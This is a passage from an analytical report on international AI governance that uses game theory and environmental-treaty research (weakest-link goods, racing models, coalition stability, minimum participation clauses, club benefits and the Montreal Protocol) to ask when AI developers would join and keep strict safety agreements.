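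A limit on dangerous systems follows the weakest-link rule. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model beyond some threshold until certain safeguards exist, one developer that crosses the threshold defeats it, however far below the others stay. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI chips with built-in checks on their use. They expect most policy goals to need some assurance that all relevant actors comply, but they would tolerate small amounts of unregistered computing power because these would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models. A small firm that could not reach the threshold can therefore stay out without defeating the limit.

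Hirshleifer's results seem encouraging for such limits. He found that, compared with the sum rule, people undersupply a public good much less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in experiments. People undersupply a weakest-link good less because nobody can free-ride on it. If I build my stretch of the wall lower than everyone else's, I lower my own protection by the same amount.

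There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to AI developers. First, Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the system's reliability, because the others have no reason to do more than it does. If costs differ, each extra participant makes it more likely that someone's costs are very high, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. Second, a builder earns nothing from a gap in the wall, but a developer that trains past the limit while its rivals hold back may win their customers. Barrett classes this separately as "mutual restraint", gives the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example, and considers such agreements hard to enforce. AI Impacts applies the idea to governments that might race to build superintelligence, but the incentive is much the same for companies.

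### Five developers and one outsider

In an illustrative example, five developers each have an independent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. That chance is 2% for a developer that joins a regime and follows its rules, and 10% for one that stays out. The chance of at least one disaster is one minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. If all five join, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one stays out, it is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or 17.0%.

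| Who follows the rules | Risk per member | Risk per outsider | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% | 41.0% |
| All five | 2% | – | 9.6% |
| Four | 2% | 10% | 17.0% |
| Four, under stricter rules | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Four, with no risk at all | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |
| All five, under milder rules | 3% | – | 14.1% |

The single outsider raises the total risk by more than three quarters. The four members can bring the total down to 13.5% by tightening their rules until each has only a 1% chance of disaster. A milder regime that all five joined would do better than this only if it kept each developer's risk below about 2.9%. Even if the four members became perfectly safe, the total would be 10.0%, slightly more than if all five had accepted the original rules.

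But a regime of four developers is far better than none. Without rules the risk would be 41.0%, so the four members achieve about three quarters of the reduction that all five could.

These comparisons depend heavily on how dangerous the outsider is. If its risk were below about 5.9%, four developers at 1% plus the outsider would be safer than all five at 2%. A company may dislike common rules and still hold back a model over safety concerns, as Meta says it did. Another may stay out because it doesn't want to test at all. A developer's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of how much safety is lost.

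Independence is another strong assumption. If the risks instead overlapped completely, whatever caused a disaster at a safer developer would also cause one at every riskier developer, and the total risk would equal that of the riskiest one. It would be 2% with everyone in and 10% with one outside. The outsider would then be a true weakest link, because the four members could not reduce the total risk at all by tightening their own rules. Developers that use similar training methods, as A suspected of its rivals in the earlier example, are somewhere between independence and complete overlap.

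*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) studies such in-between situations, which it calls "weaker-link", and treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme case. The five-developer example is a mild case, because the first developer to join lowers the total risk by 5.2 percentage points and the fifth lowers it by 7.4. The last major developer to join adds the most safety, even if it is no more dangerous than the others were.

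### Racing when a rival stays out

The example so far keeps each developer's risk fixed. A member that sees D catching up might shorten its own tests, so D's absence could make the members more dangerous too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally.

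Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, not even their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its project riskier by ε, which hurts it in the cases where it would have won anyway, and these have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

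When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams, it is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60%. These percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. When μ and e both equal 1, merging all five teams would cut the risk from 80% to zero, because there would be no race and no reason to skimp on safety. If four merged and one stayed out, two teams would remain and the risk would be 50%. The four would achieve only three eighths of the possible reduction, compared with three quarters in the five-developer example. This calculation underrates the merged team, because the formula treats it as no more capable than the outsider.

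If every team's capability is known to all, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so it could expect less than 0.2 from the race. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety to win, and the leader doesn't need to lower its own any further. An outsider close behind the leader makes the leader less safe, but one far behind may have no effect. In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the harm that a slower developer might do later.

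In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race no matter how much they would all lose in a disaster. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates formulas that produce this result. Suppose that entering the race costs 10, the loser gets 20% of the prize, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a failure costs every firm 1,000. A firm then prefers to be first once the prize is worth about 21, although being first has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds about 328. If a failure costs every firm 10,000 instead, the break-even prize rises to about 3,141, but firms still start racing at about 21.

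If a firm expects its rival to go ahead even if it holds back, the size of the loss from a disaster doesn't affect its choice. It would suffer the same disaster either way, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning fails if the rival's choice depends on what the firm does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. For this and other reasons, it rejects the common view of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma.

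### When two firms can hold each other back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model rival firms that respond to each other. They wrote it after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and they ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement.

Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is all the progress it has made so far. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. Call its distance above the threshold D, here a distance and not a developer. The hazard, or rate at which a disaster may strike, is:

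- zero if D is zero or negative;
- λ₀ + φ(D) if D is positive, where φ never falls as D grows, but rises less and less steeply.

In this model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Development costs nothing. Safety is a weakest-link good because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so a pause by the firm that is behind makes no one safer.

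Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, if the firms are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then advance together at speed g. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour. Which patterns qualify depends on the "effective hazard", a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual hazard:

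- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. When both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), so pacing together is worthwhile only if the danger it avoids is at least that large. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. It therefore takes more danger to make a firm slow down while its rival races than to make both firms prefer slowing down together.

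In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing expects 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. So it races, even though both firms would gain from agreeing to slow down if each expected the other to keep the agreement.

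Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not want such an agreement, but the public still might. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger too small to worry them could be far too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

The threat of a future race can stop a firm from cheating on a pacing agreement it likes, but it cannot create an agreement if one firm would rather race. Under this threat, both firms pace until either breaks away, and then both race forever. A firm must therefore weigh a short-lived lead against a permanent race. Provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, so that racing is a believable response, the threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to mutual racing at every stage.

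Firms can also hide their progress. Suppose a rival learns of a new model only when the developer releases it, after a fixed delay. If the developer secretly races for six months and g is 0.5, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff and the actual hazard never reaches the upper one, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting progress before release. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short the delay is, so evaluators can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

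Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. In their model, disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability. The results differ largely because of timing. Their teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead the leader to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and good information lets them respond to a breach before the violator benefits. Knowing an outsider's progress would help members of a regime most if they could respond in a way the outsider cared about. An outsider is also less likely than a member to let them inspect its work.

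Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it cannot describe a regime that most developers have joined and one has not. Suppose developers A and B hold back while C races. Once C overtakes them, C's speed determines the danger, and further restraint by A and B doesn't reduce it. They could threaten to race too, but carrying out the threat would also end the restraint between them. They would have to decide whether C's conduct releases them from their promises to each other, a question that never arises with two firms. The model also doesn't show how many outsiders a regime could tolerate, or how far outsiders could catch up before the members gave up restraint.

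Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that pacing doesn't necessarily fail when a rival catches up. If the safety threshold is close enough, a leader may wait for a racing follower because it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That would treat all American developers as a single player, but they have not yet agreed on pacing among themselves.

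### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese developers are the most important group largely outside the current arrangements. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. So even a developer that signs every agreement creates a gap in coverage if it releases a dangerous model with open weights.

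How much this matters for a limit on the most capable systems depends on how far behind these models are. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models from all countries at about three months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between the two figures suggests that such estimates depend heavily on which models and dates are compared. Both estimates are based on general benchmark scores and predate most models released in 2026. The lag in a particular dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, may also be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

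If the lag is about seven months and American developers agree not to cross a threshold they could have crossed in January, a developer outside the agreement could cross it in about August and publish the resulting model. The agreement would still delay such models by about seven months, which people could use to repair software, prepare defences or find better ways to control them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outsider's arrival is harmless if the safety threshold has by then risen above the capability of the outsider's AI. Some safety measures, such as monitoring a company's customers, would not count towards that threshold because they do nothing about a model that people run at home.

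Because of this lag, American developers could also slow down somewhat without China overtaking them, contrary to the objection that they dare not slow down at all. If the leading developers stopped completely while a follower kept up its present speed, their seven-month lead would last seven months. If they worked at half speed, it would last fourteen. If all the leaders waited six weeks, as Anthropic announced it would for its next model, they would use up about a fifth of the lead. More generally, in Armstrong and colleagues' result for known capabilities, the leader can choose more safety the larger its lead is.

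The leaders can use this time only once, unless the follower slows down too, which it may do if it depends on them. Developers that learn from published research, or train their models on the outputs of better models, will have less to copy when the leading models stop improving. In that case, the simple calculation would understate how long the lead lasts. But a follower with enough chips and good ideas of its own might speed up when it sees a chance to win.

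The calculation also assumes that every developer near the frontier slows down. If four American companies agree to halve their pace and a fifth refuses, how long the four can go before being overtaken depends on how far behind the fifth is. It may be a few weeks behind, even if the nearest Chinese developer is much further back.

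## Why would a developer join strict rules, and why would it stay?

If four companies agree to slow down and a fifth can gain by refusing, each of the four can also gain by leaving. A strict arrangement therefore needs developers that prefer joining to staying out and still want to be members after they join. Economists have studied this problem mostly for environmental treaties, because nobody can force a country to sign one.

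### Six firms and a testing rule

The economist Scott Barrett set out the basic theory. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models treaties that no third party can enforce, so that they last only if they serve each member's own interests. Such a treaty needs a stable coalition, which is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Let M(k) be what each member gets when k firms belong, and O(k) what each outsider gets. A coalition of k firms is stable if:

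- M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving;
- O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, calls these conditions internal and external stability and credits them to d'Aspremont and colleagues (1983).

Suppose six identical developers consider joining a strict testing rule. Each member pays 2.5 for testing, which gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. If k developers join, each member nets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k. No developer would test alone, since it would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 1.

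| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All six firms together | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 21 | 5 |

The only stable coalition has three members. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 0.5 if they kept testing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing instead of the 0.5 it nets by staying. An outsider gets 3 and would net only 1.5 as the fourth member, so it stays out. In a coalition of four or more, the others would keep testing if one left, so each member does better by leaving.

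The three members then get 0.5 each, and the three free riders get 3 each. Full membership would give every firm 3.5, doubling the group's total gain. But each firm would do best as the only outsider, with a payoff of 5.

The coalition of three survives only because the other two would stop testing if one member left. If they kept testing, the leaver would get 2, and no coalition of any size would be stable. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the general pattern as a carrot and a stick, in which a coalition does more when a country joins and punishes a country that leaves by doing less. Doing less also hurts the remaining members. AI developers might find this hard, because they would have to make their own models less safe to show a former member that they were serious.

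*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses the same kind of payoffs and concludes that the more there is to gain from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it. Changing the cost in the six-firm example shows why. If testing costs 5.5, five firms would lose by continuing without the sixth, so full membership is stable, but each firm gains only 0.5, for a total of 3. If testing costs 1.5, full membership would be worth 27 to the group, but the stable coalition has only two members and the group gains 9. Useful, low-cost rules are hard to protect from free riders because the remaining members would keep following them after a firm left.

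Barrett assumes identical countries and warns against applying the theory carelessly to other settings. AI developers differ in size and compete with each other, so one that leaves may gain customers as well as save money. For an agreement between two rival states, Aarne and Petrie ask how much the first side to break it would improve its chance of winning the AI race. States could suddenly abandon an agreement that only verifies what they do, but the first to do so might gain less than under other designs, presumably because its rival could restart just as quickly. Aarne and Petrie also expect an agreement to last longer if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a state that left would then lose more security.

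### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, duties begin only once a stated number or share of parties has joined. Suppose the six firms set the number at six. If five have signed, the sixth gets 3.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, because the rule never takes effect without it. Without the clause, it could have stayed outside and gotten 5. Since the rule needs all six signatures, every firm has the same reason to sign. Signing early is also safe, because a firm owes nothing until all the others have signed.

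But the five may not stick to the clause. If the sixth firm refuses to join, they can net 2.5 each by testing anyway, or nothing by obeying the clause. They will be tempted to lower the required number to five, and a sixth firm that foresees this will stay out and collect 5. The fifth firm can then reason the same way about the other four, and the fourth about the other three. The group stops shrinking at three members, the same size it would have been without a clause.

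Barrett (1998) builds this objection into his theory by counting a threat as credible only if those who must carry it out would not all prefer to drop it when the time came. In a large group, members who punish a deserter by ending their own cooperation lose a lot themselves, so they would rather renegotiate. He therefore rejects the result, common in the theory of repeated games, that patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size.

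Firms have a tool that countries lack. Barrett notes that where firms may lawfully cooperate, they can write a contract that courts can enforce. A five-year contract could keep developers in the arrangement, since it would stop them from resigning just before a launch. It would do less to get them to join, because no court will make a firm sign. The firms that have signed could also agree among themselves to waive the five-year commitment, though this would be harder if the contract gave someone else, such as a regulator, a veto over changes.

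Developers sometimes promise informally to hold back if their rivals do. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to match one another's emissions cuts. If the countries are free to break those promises, the promises are "cheap talk", and emissions are as high as they would have been without them. A developer's promise to pause if others do has the same weakness until somebody can hold the developer to it. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators was somewhat firmer, since Anthropic had already committed itself.

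### Benefits for members only

A regime can also make membership more valuable, which doesn't depend on a threat that its makers would regret carrying out. An outsider that joins gives up 2.5 and gains 1 from its own testing, a net loss of 1.5. If the regime gives members a benefit worth more than 1.5 that outsiders can't get, every firm does better inside, however many others have joined. For example, a members-only benefit of 2 would raise each firm's net gain under full membership to 5.5. A firm that left would get only 5 if the others carried on without it, so it would stay.

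Economists use the term "club good" for something that a group shares but can keep from outsiders. James Buchanan developed the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). In a swimming club, a standard example, new members reduce each person's bill, but eventually the pool gets too crowded. A club that shares warnings about unrepaired flaws can also get too large, because each extra company is another place where an attacker could steal the warnings.

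Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). A factory that joins pays to pollute less. Its neighbours enjoy the cleaner air whether or not they paid for it, but only members share in the programme's reputation. That reputation depends on how all the members behave, so one that neglects its duties makes membership less attractive to the rest. Strict rules raise the cost of joining but can also make the reputation more valuable.

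William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) goes further and would penalize countries for staying out, through a tariff on imports from outside the club. *Earth stewardship* instead describes his proposal as a group of countries that give one another trade benefits, which others can obtain by adopting climate-friendly policies. In the six-firm example, charging each outsider more than 1.5 would affect its decision as much as giving each member a benefit of that size, but an outsider that was charged would be worse off than before.

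An AI body could withhold several things:

- Warnings and test results. Members already produce them, so they cost little to offer. But an outsider that misses a warning may have an accident that hurts the members too.
- A certificate. Its value depends on whether customers, insurers or governments ask for one.
- Insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own), to cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks.
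- Joint research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for international AI laboratories, which could reserve some of their results for members.
- Computing power, which a later section discusses.
- Access to a market. Only governments can withhold this.

The most valuable items on the list depend on governments. Trout does not expect the insurer he proposes to appear unless the law makes cover compulsory. If cover were optional, a developer might see little need for it, because the developer can't lose more than it owns, however large the damage. Developers can share warnings without government involvement, but the warnings may be worth too little to persuade them to join. xAI may have stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum because it thought the information wasn't worth the cost of membership, or because it would not have met the entry requirements.

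Members could instead pay an outsider to join. When a fourth firm joins three members, each of the three gains 1, so together they could pay it a little over 1.5 and still gain overall. But each of the three would then rather be the firm that gets paid. If one left and waited for an offer, the scheme would soon run out of payers. Payments work better when a contract already binds the original members.

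A deposit can help keep members in. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a refund scheme to supply the three kinds of incentive a treaty needs: to join with serious commitments, to stay, and to comply. In a simpler version for developers, each would pay a deposit on joining and lose it on leaving. In the six-firm example, a firm gains 1.5 by leaving a full coalition, so a deposit above 1.5 would keep it in. If the figures are annual, the deposit would have to cover the gain for every year the firm expected to stay out. But a deposit doesn't make joining more attractive, and a firm that doubts its own commitment will dislike it.

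### Why a minimum number and a benefit work well together

Some benefits of joining grow with membership. A certificate means little to customers if only two developers hold it, but if all developers except one have it, customers may distrust the one that doesn't. Suppose that each member of the six-firm group gains an extra 0.4 for every other member. If three firms have joined, a fourth would gain 1.2, less than the 1.5 it would lose by joining, so the group stays at three. But if four have joined, a fifth would gain 1.6, so it joins, and the sixth then has an even stronger reason to join.

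The group can therefore settle at three members or at six. A minimum participation clause of five would help it grow past three, since firms could sign without risk until five were ready to start together. A firm that then left would get 4, compared with 4.1 for staying, even if the other four carried on, so members would have a reason to stay without believing that the group would dissolve if one of them left.

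### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty to combine the two remedies is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement between governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty was to take effect once it had been ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Because of the consumption threshold, small consumers could not have brought the treaty into force on their own, however many ratified it. According to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of CFC consumption.

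The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that the bans on imports and exports kept manufacturers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to the members. The bans also made the treaty more attractive with each new member, because outsiders lost access to one more market. Almost every country eventually joined. Barrett (1998) contrasts the Montreal treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which borrowed several of its features but had no penalty for staying out.

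However, Montreal was an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that scientists agreed on the cause, industry had reasonable substitutes, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. For some influential states, acting alone was worthwhile. The equivalent in the six-firm example is a firm whose testing costs less than 1, so it would test without any agreement. Finus adds that an international fund helped poorer countries take part. Because all these conditions favoured cooperation, we can't tell from Montreal how much the trade ban achieved by itself.

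AI developers could fairly easily copy the Montreal Protocol's entry threshold. A limit on training might take effect once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier models had signed. Since one developer that stays out can defeat such a limit, the threshold would probably have to be higher than Montreal's, and the agreement would have to name the most important developers as required signatories.

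The trade ban is harder for companies to copy, because only governments can close a country's market to a company's rivals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would certify whether states met common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The review compares this to the market ban in the EU's AI Act, and argues that if leading states such as the United States and China adopted a similar scheme, others would have a strong incentive to sign. But those two would have to agree first, and the trade ban gives neither a strong reason to join while the other stays out.

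A ban on AI products would also be easier to evade than a ban on chemicals. Customs officers can find a tank of CFCs, but they can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. The ban would hurt a company that relies on paying customers abroad much more than one that gives its models away. A factory that gave up CFCs could also keep making refrigerators with substitute chemicals, but a developer that stops short of a capability threshold has nothing comparable to sell. This difference matters less for a rule that only requires better testing, because the developer keeps its product and loses some time.

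### How an information-sharing group can unravel

In Barrett's examples, outsiders benefit from the members' work, so each new member makes staying out more attractive. The opposite happens when members share information only with one another, because outsiders miss more as the group grows. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies such groups. Its main example is a set of banks that each see part of a money-laundering network and could catch more criminals by combining what they know. Ni, Zheng and Birge suggest that the model also applies to companies that share intelligence about cyberattacks, but they do not discuss AI developers.

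In the model, a firm joins if the benefit of better detection outweighs the cost of investigations and the risk of revealing secrets. Firms that already detect well on their own need a larger gain to join. The group must therefore reach a minimum size before joining is worthwhile, and without rewards for contributing it can collapse. When the least committed member leaves, the shared information gets worse, which may lead the next to leave, and so on. Ni and colleagues compare this to an insurance market that loses its healthiest customers.

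For example, suppose that each of six developers gains 0.5 from every other member's reports, and that membership costs them 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.6. In a full group each gains 2.5, which covers the costs of all but the last. When that firm leaves, the others gain only 2.0, so the firm with costs of 2.4 leaves too. The remaining four gain 1.5 each, which is too little for the firm with costs of 1.9, and the group keeps shrinking until one firm is left. A payment of 0.2 to the firm with costs of 2.6 would have kept all six in the group. A regime might therefore benefit from paying its most reluctant member, even if the others think this unfair.

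A strong developer with good testers may well be that reluctant member, because it would learn the least from the others and give away the most. Losing it would also hurt the others more than losing any other member.

Members can also stay but report too little. Ni and colleagues find that when competition is intense, a voluntary group without rewards for honest reporting can leave everyone worse off than having no group. Members hold back what they know, the shared results mislead them, and they still bear the costs of taking part. In simulations with artificial banking data, banks working separately achieved 54% of the best possible result. Compulsory sharing without rewards raised this only to 56%, while sharing with Ni and colleagues' proposed rewards reached 87%.

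These rewards are credits for early reports that prove accurate once the facts are known. A firm with more credit could get lower regulatory penalties or better access to the shared results, which are again members-only benefits. A developer could earn credit for each warning that later proved correct. But the scheme works best with many members, because each firm's report then has little effect on its costs. With six developers, each would still have a noticeable reason to understate a problem. Serious AI accidents are also rarer than suspicious bank transfers, so it might take years to learn whose warnings were accurate.

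### Does a broader regime need milder rules?

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that countries keep their treaties because the treaties require little. They were responding to scholars who thought that treaties needed little enforcement because countries mostly kept them. In later work, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that agreements that start with a few committed members tend to become more demanding than those that start with many.

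Barrett (1998) tests the first dispute by assuming that every country keeps every promise it makes. Even then, only a few countries may join a demanding treaty, because nothing obliges a country to make the promise. He also finds that a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can usually deter them from cheating. A member that cheats does no more harm than one that leaves, so the same threat deters both, provided the other members notice the cheating.

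To illustrate the usual argument for keeping a group small, Gilligan imagines eleven countries that must choose one common level of pollution, ranked from the one that wants the least to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote, the sixth country's preference wins. If only the first five belong, the third country's preference wins, so the rule is stricter. Gilligan also notes that the two cleanest countries could then pollute more than before and still comply. A common rule for AI testing could likewise let the most careful developer relax its testing.

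In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) conjecture that groups will restrict membership more when members are tempted to cheat, and when it is hard to tell who really wants to cooperate. They expect broader membership when the parties mainly disagree about who should bear the burden, since more parties allow more bargains. AI developers have all three problems at once. The temptation to cheat favours a small group with hard entry tests, but disputes over the burden favour a larger one.

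Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from giving every member the same duty. Suppose three developers are willing to contribute 10, 20 and 40 units of safety work. A common rule that all three accept can require only 10 each, or 30 in total. If the least willing developer stays out, the other two can accept 20 each, or 40 in total. But if each developer has its own duty, all three can join and contribute 70 in total, because the first developer's smaller duty doesn't lower what the others contribute.

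Including a reluctant party can make the others do more. In one of Gilligan's numerical examples, without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four, with separate limits, reduces the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. The fifth country cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others value that cut so much that three of them accept much deeper cuts than they would in the smaller treaty.

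The fifth country would still rather stay out. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty fails if any invited country rejects it, which he admits is a limitation. This assumption amounts to a minimum participation clause that nobody can waive, so it has the weakness described earlier. His result shows that members don't have to weaken a regime's rules to include a reluctant developer, but they may still need a members-only benefit to get that developer to join.

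Separate duties also have drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, find that a uniform agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, while separate agreements fit each state better but multiply the cost of making them. Six developers would need fifteen contracts to cover every pair. Kapelko argues that breaches are easier to see when there are few laboratories, but that each deal still has to settle how to share intellectual property and verify compliance. Developers would also have a reason to understate how much they could give. The developer willing to give 40 units could claim it would give only 10, especially if it competes with one whose duty really is 10.

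Some AI safety duties can vary between developers without much harm. A larger company can contribute more money or staff to joint testing, and developers of more capable models can run more tests. Varying a limit on the most dangerous training runs could do more harm, because one developer with a generous exemption could cross the threshold that the others respect. The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules is therefore likely to be sharpest for the rules that most depend on everyone joining.

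Research on other kinds of agreement is mixed on the trade-off between strict rules and wide participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that this trade-off is too simple, because an agreement can be demanding in several ways, such as how specific its duties are. An AI regime might combine modest duties with strict inspections, which could suit a developer that fears its rivals will cheat. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists when a large and varied group first makes a trade agreement, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.

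*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* contrasts narrow, demanding and long-lived agreements with broad, mild and short-lived ones, and finds that a coalition can grow large even from a small beginning. This might favour starting small. But a climate treaty can take decades to grow. If the leading AI developers are only weeks apart, recruiting the last one after three years may be too late.

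Finus reports simulations of climate agreements among twelve world regions under different membership and payment rules. With open membership and no payments between members, no coalition was stable. When any existing member could block a newcomer, a few small coalitions survived, but the best achieved about 6% of the gain possible from full cooperation. Allowing several separate groups raised this to about 12%. With open membership and payments that shared the gains according to current emissions, a coalition that included the United States and China achieved about 36%. Payment formulas based on fairness did worse because they gave large emitters less reason to join.

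A milder rule that everyone joins is sometimes better than a strict rule that only some join. Barrett (2002) argues in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better by choosing the most useful treaty that all of them will join, if the usual assumptions about rationality are relaxed somewhat. In the six-firm example, suppose that half as much testing gives each firm half the benefit, 0.5, but costs only 0.6, because the easiest tests come first. Six firms doing half the testing would produce the same total benefit as three doing all of it, at less than half the total cost. Recruiting all six would also be far easier, because each firm would lose only 0.1 by joining. A members-only benefit too small to persuade firms to accept the full rule might therefore be enough. If a more valuable benefit became available later, the rule could be extended to require the rest of the testing.

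## What must the rules contain before they change what members do?

A developer could join a safety agreement, stay in it for years and never do anything differently. How likely that is depends on the agreement's clauses, most of which matter only when something has gone wrong. Suppose developer A has a safety agreement with developers B, C and D. Two weeks before A is due to launch a model, the model fails a cyber test by finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended practice network and breaking in without human help. Whether the failure delays the launch depends on how the agreement deals with nine matters: scope, admission, duty, evidence and access, decisions and voting, penalties, appeals, exit, and amendment.

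In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made that judgement itself, under its own safety framework, whereas a shared regime would have to assign at least part of it to someone other than the developer.

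### Rules that groups make for themselves

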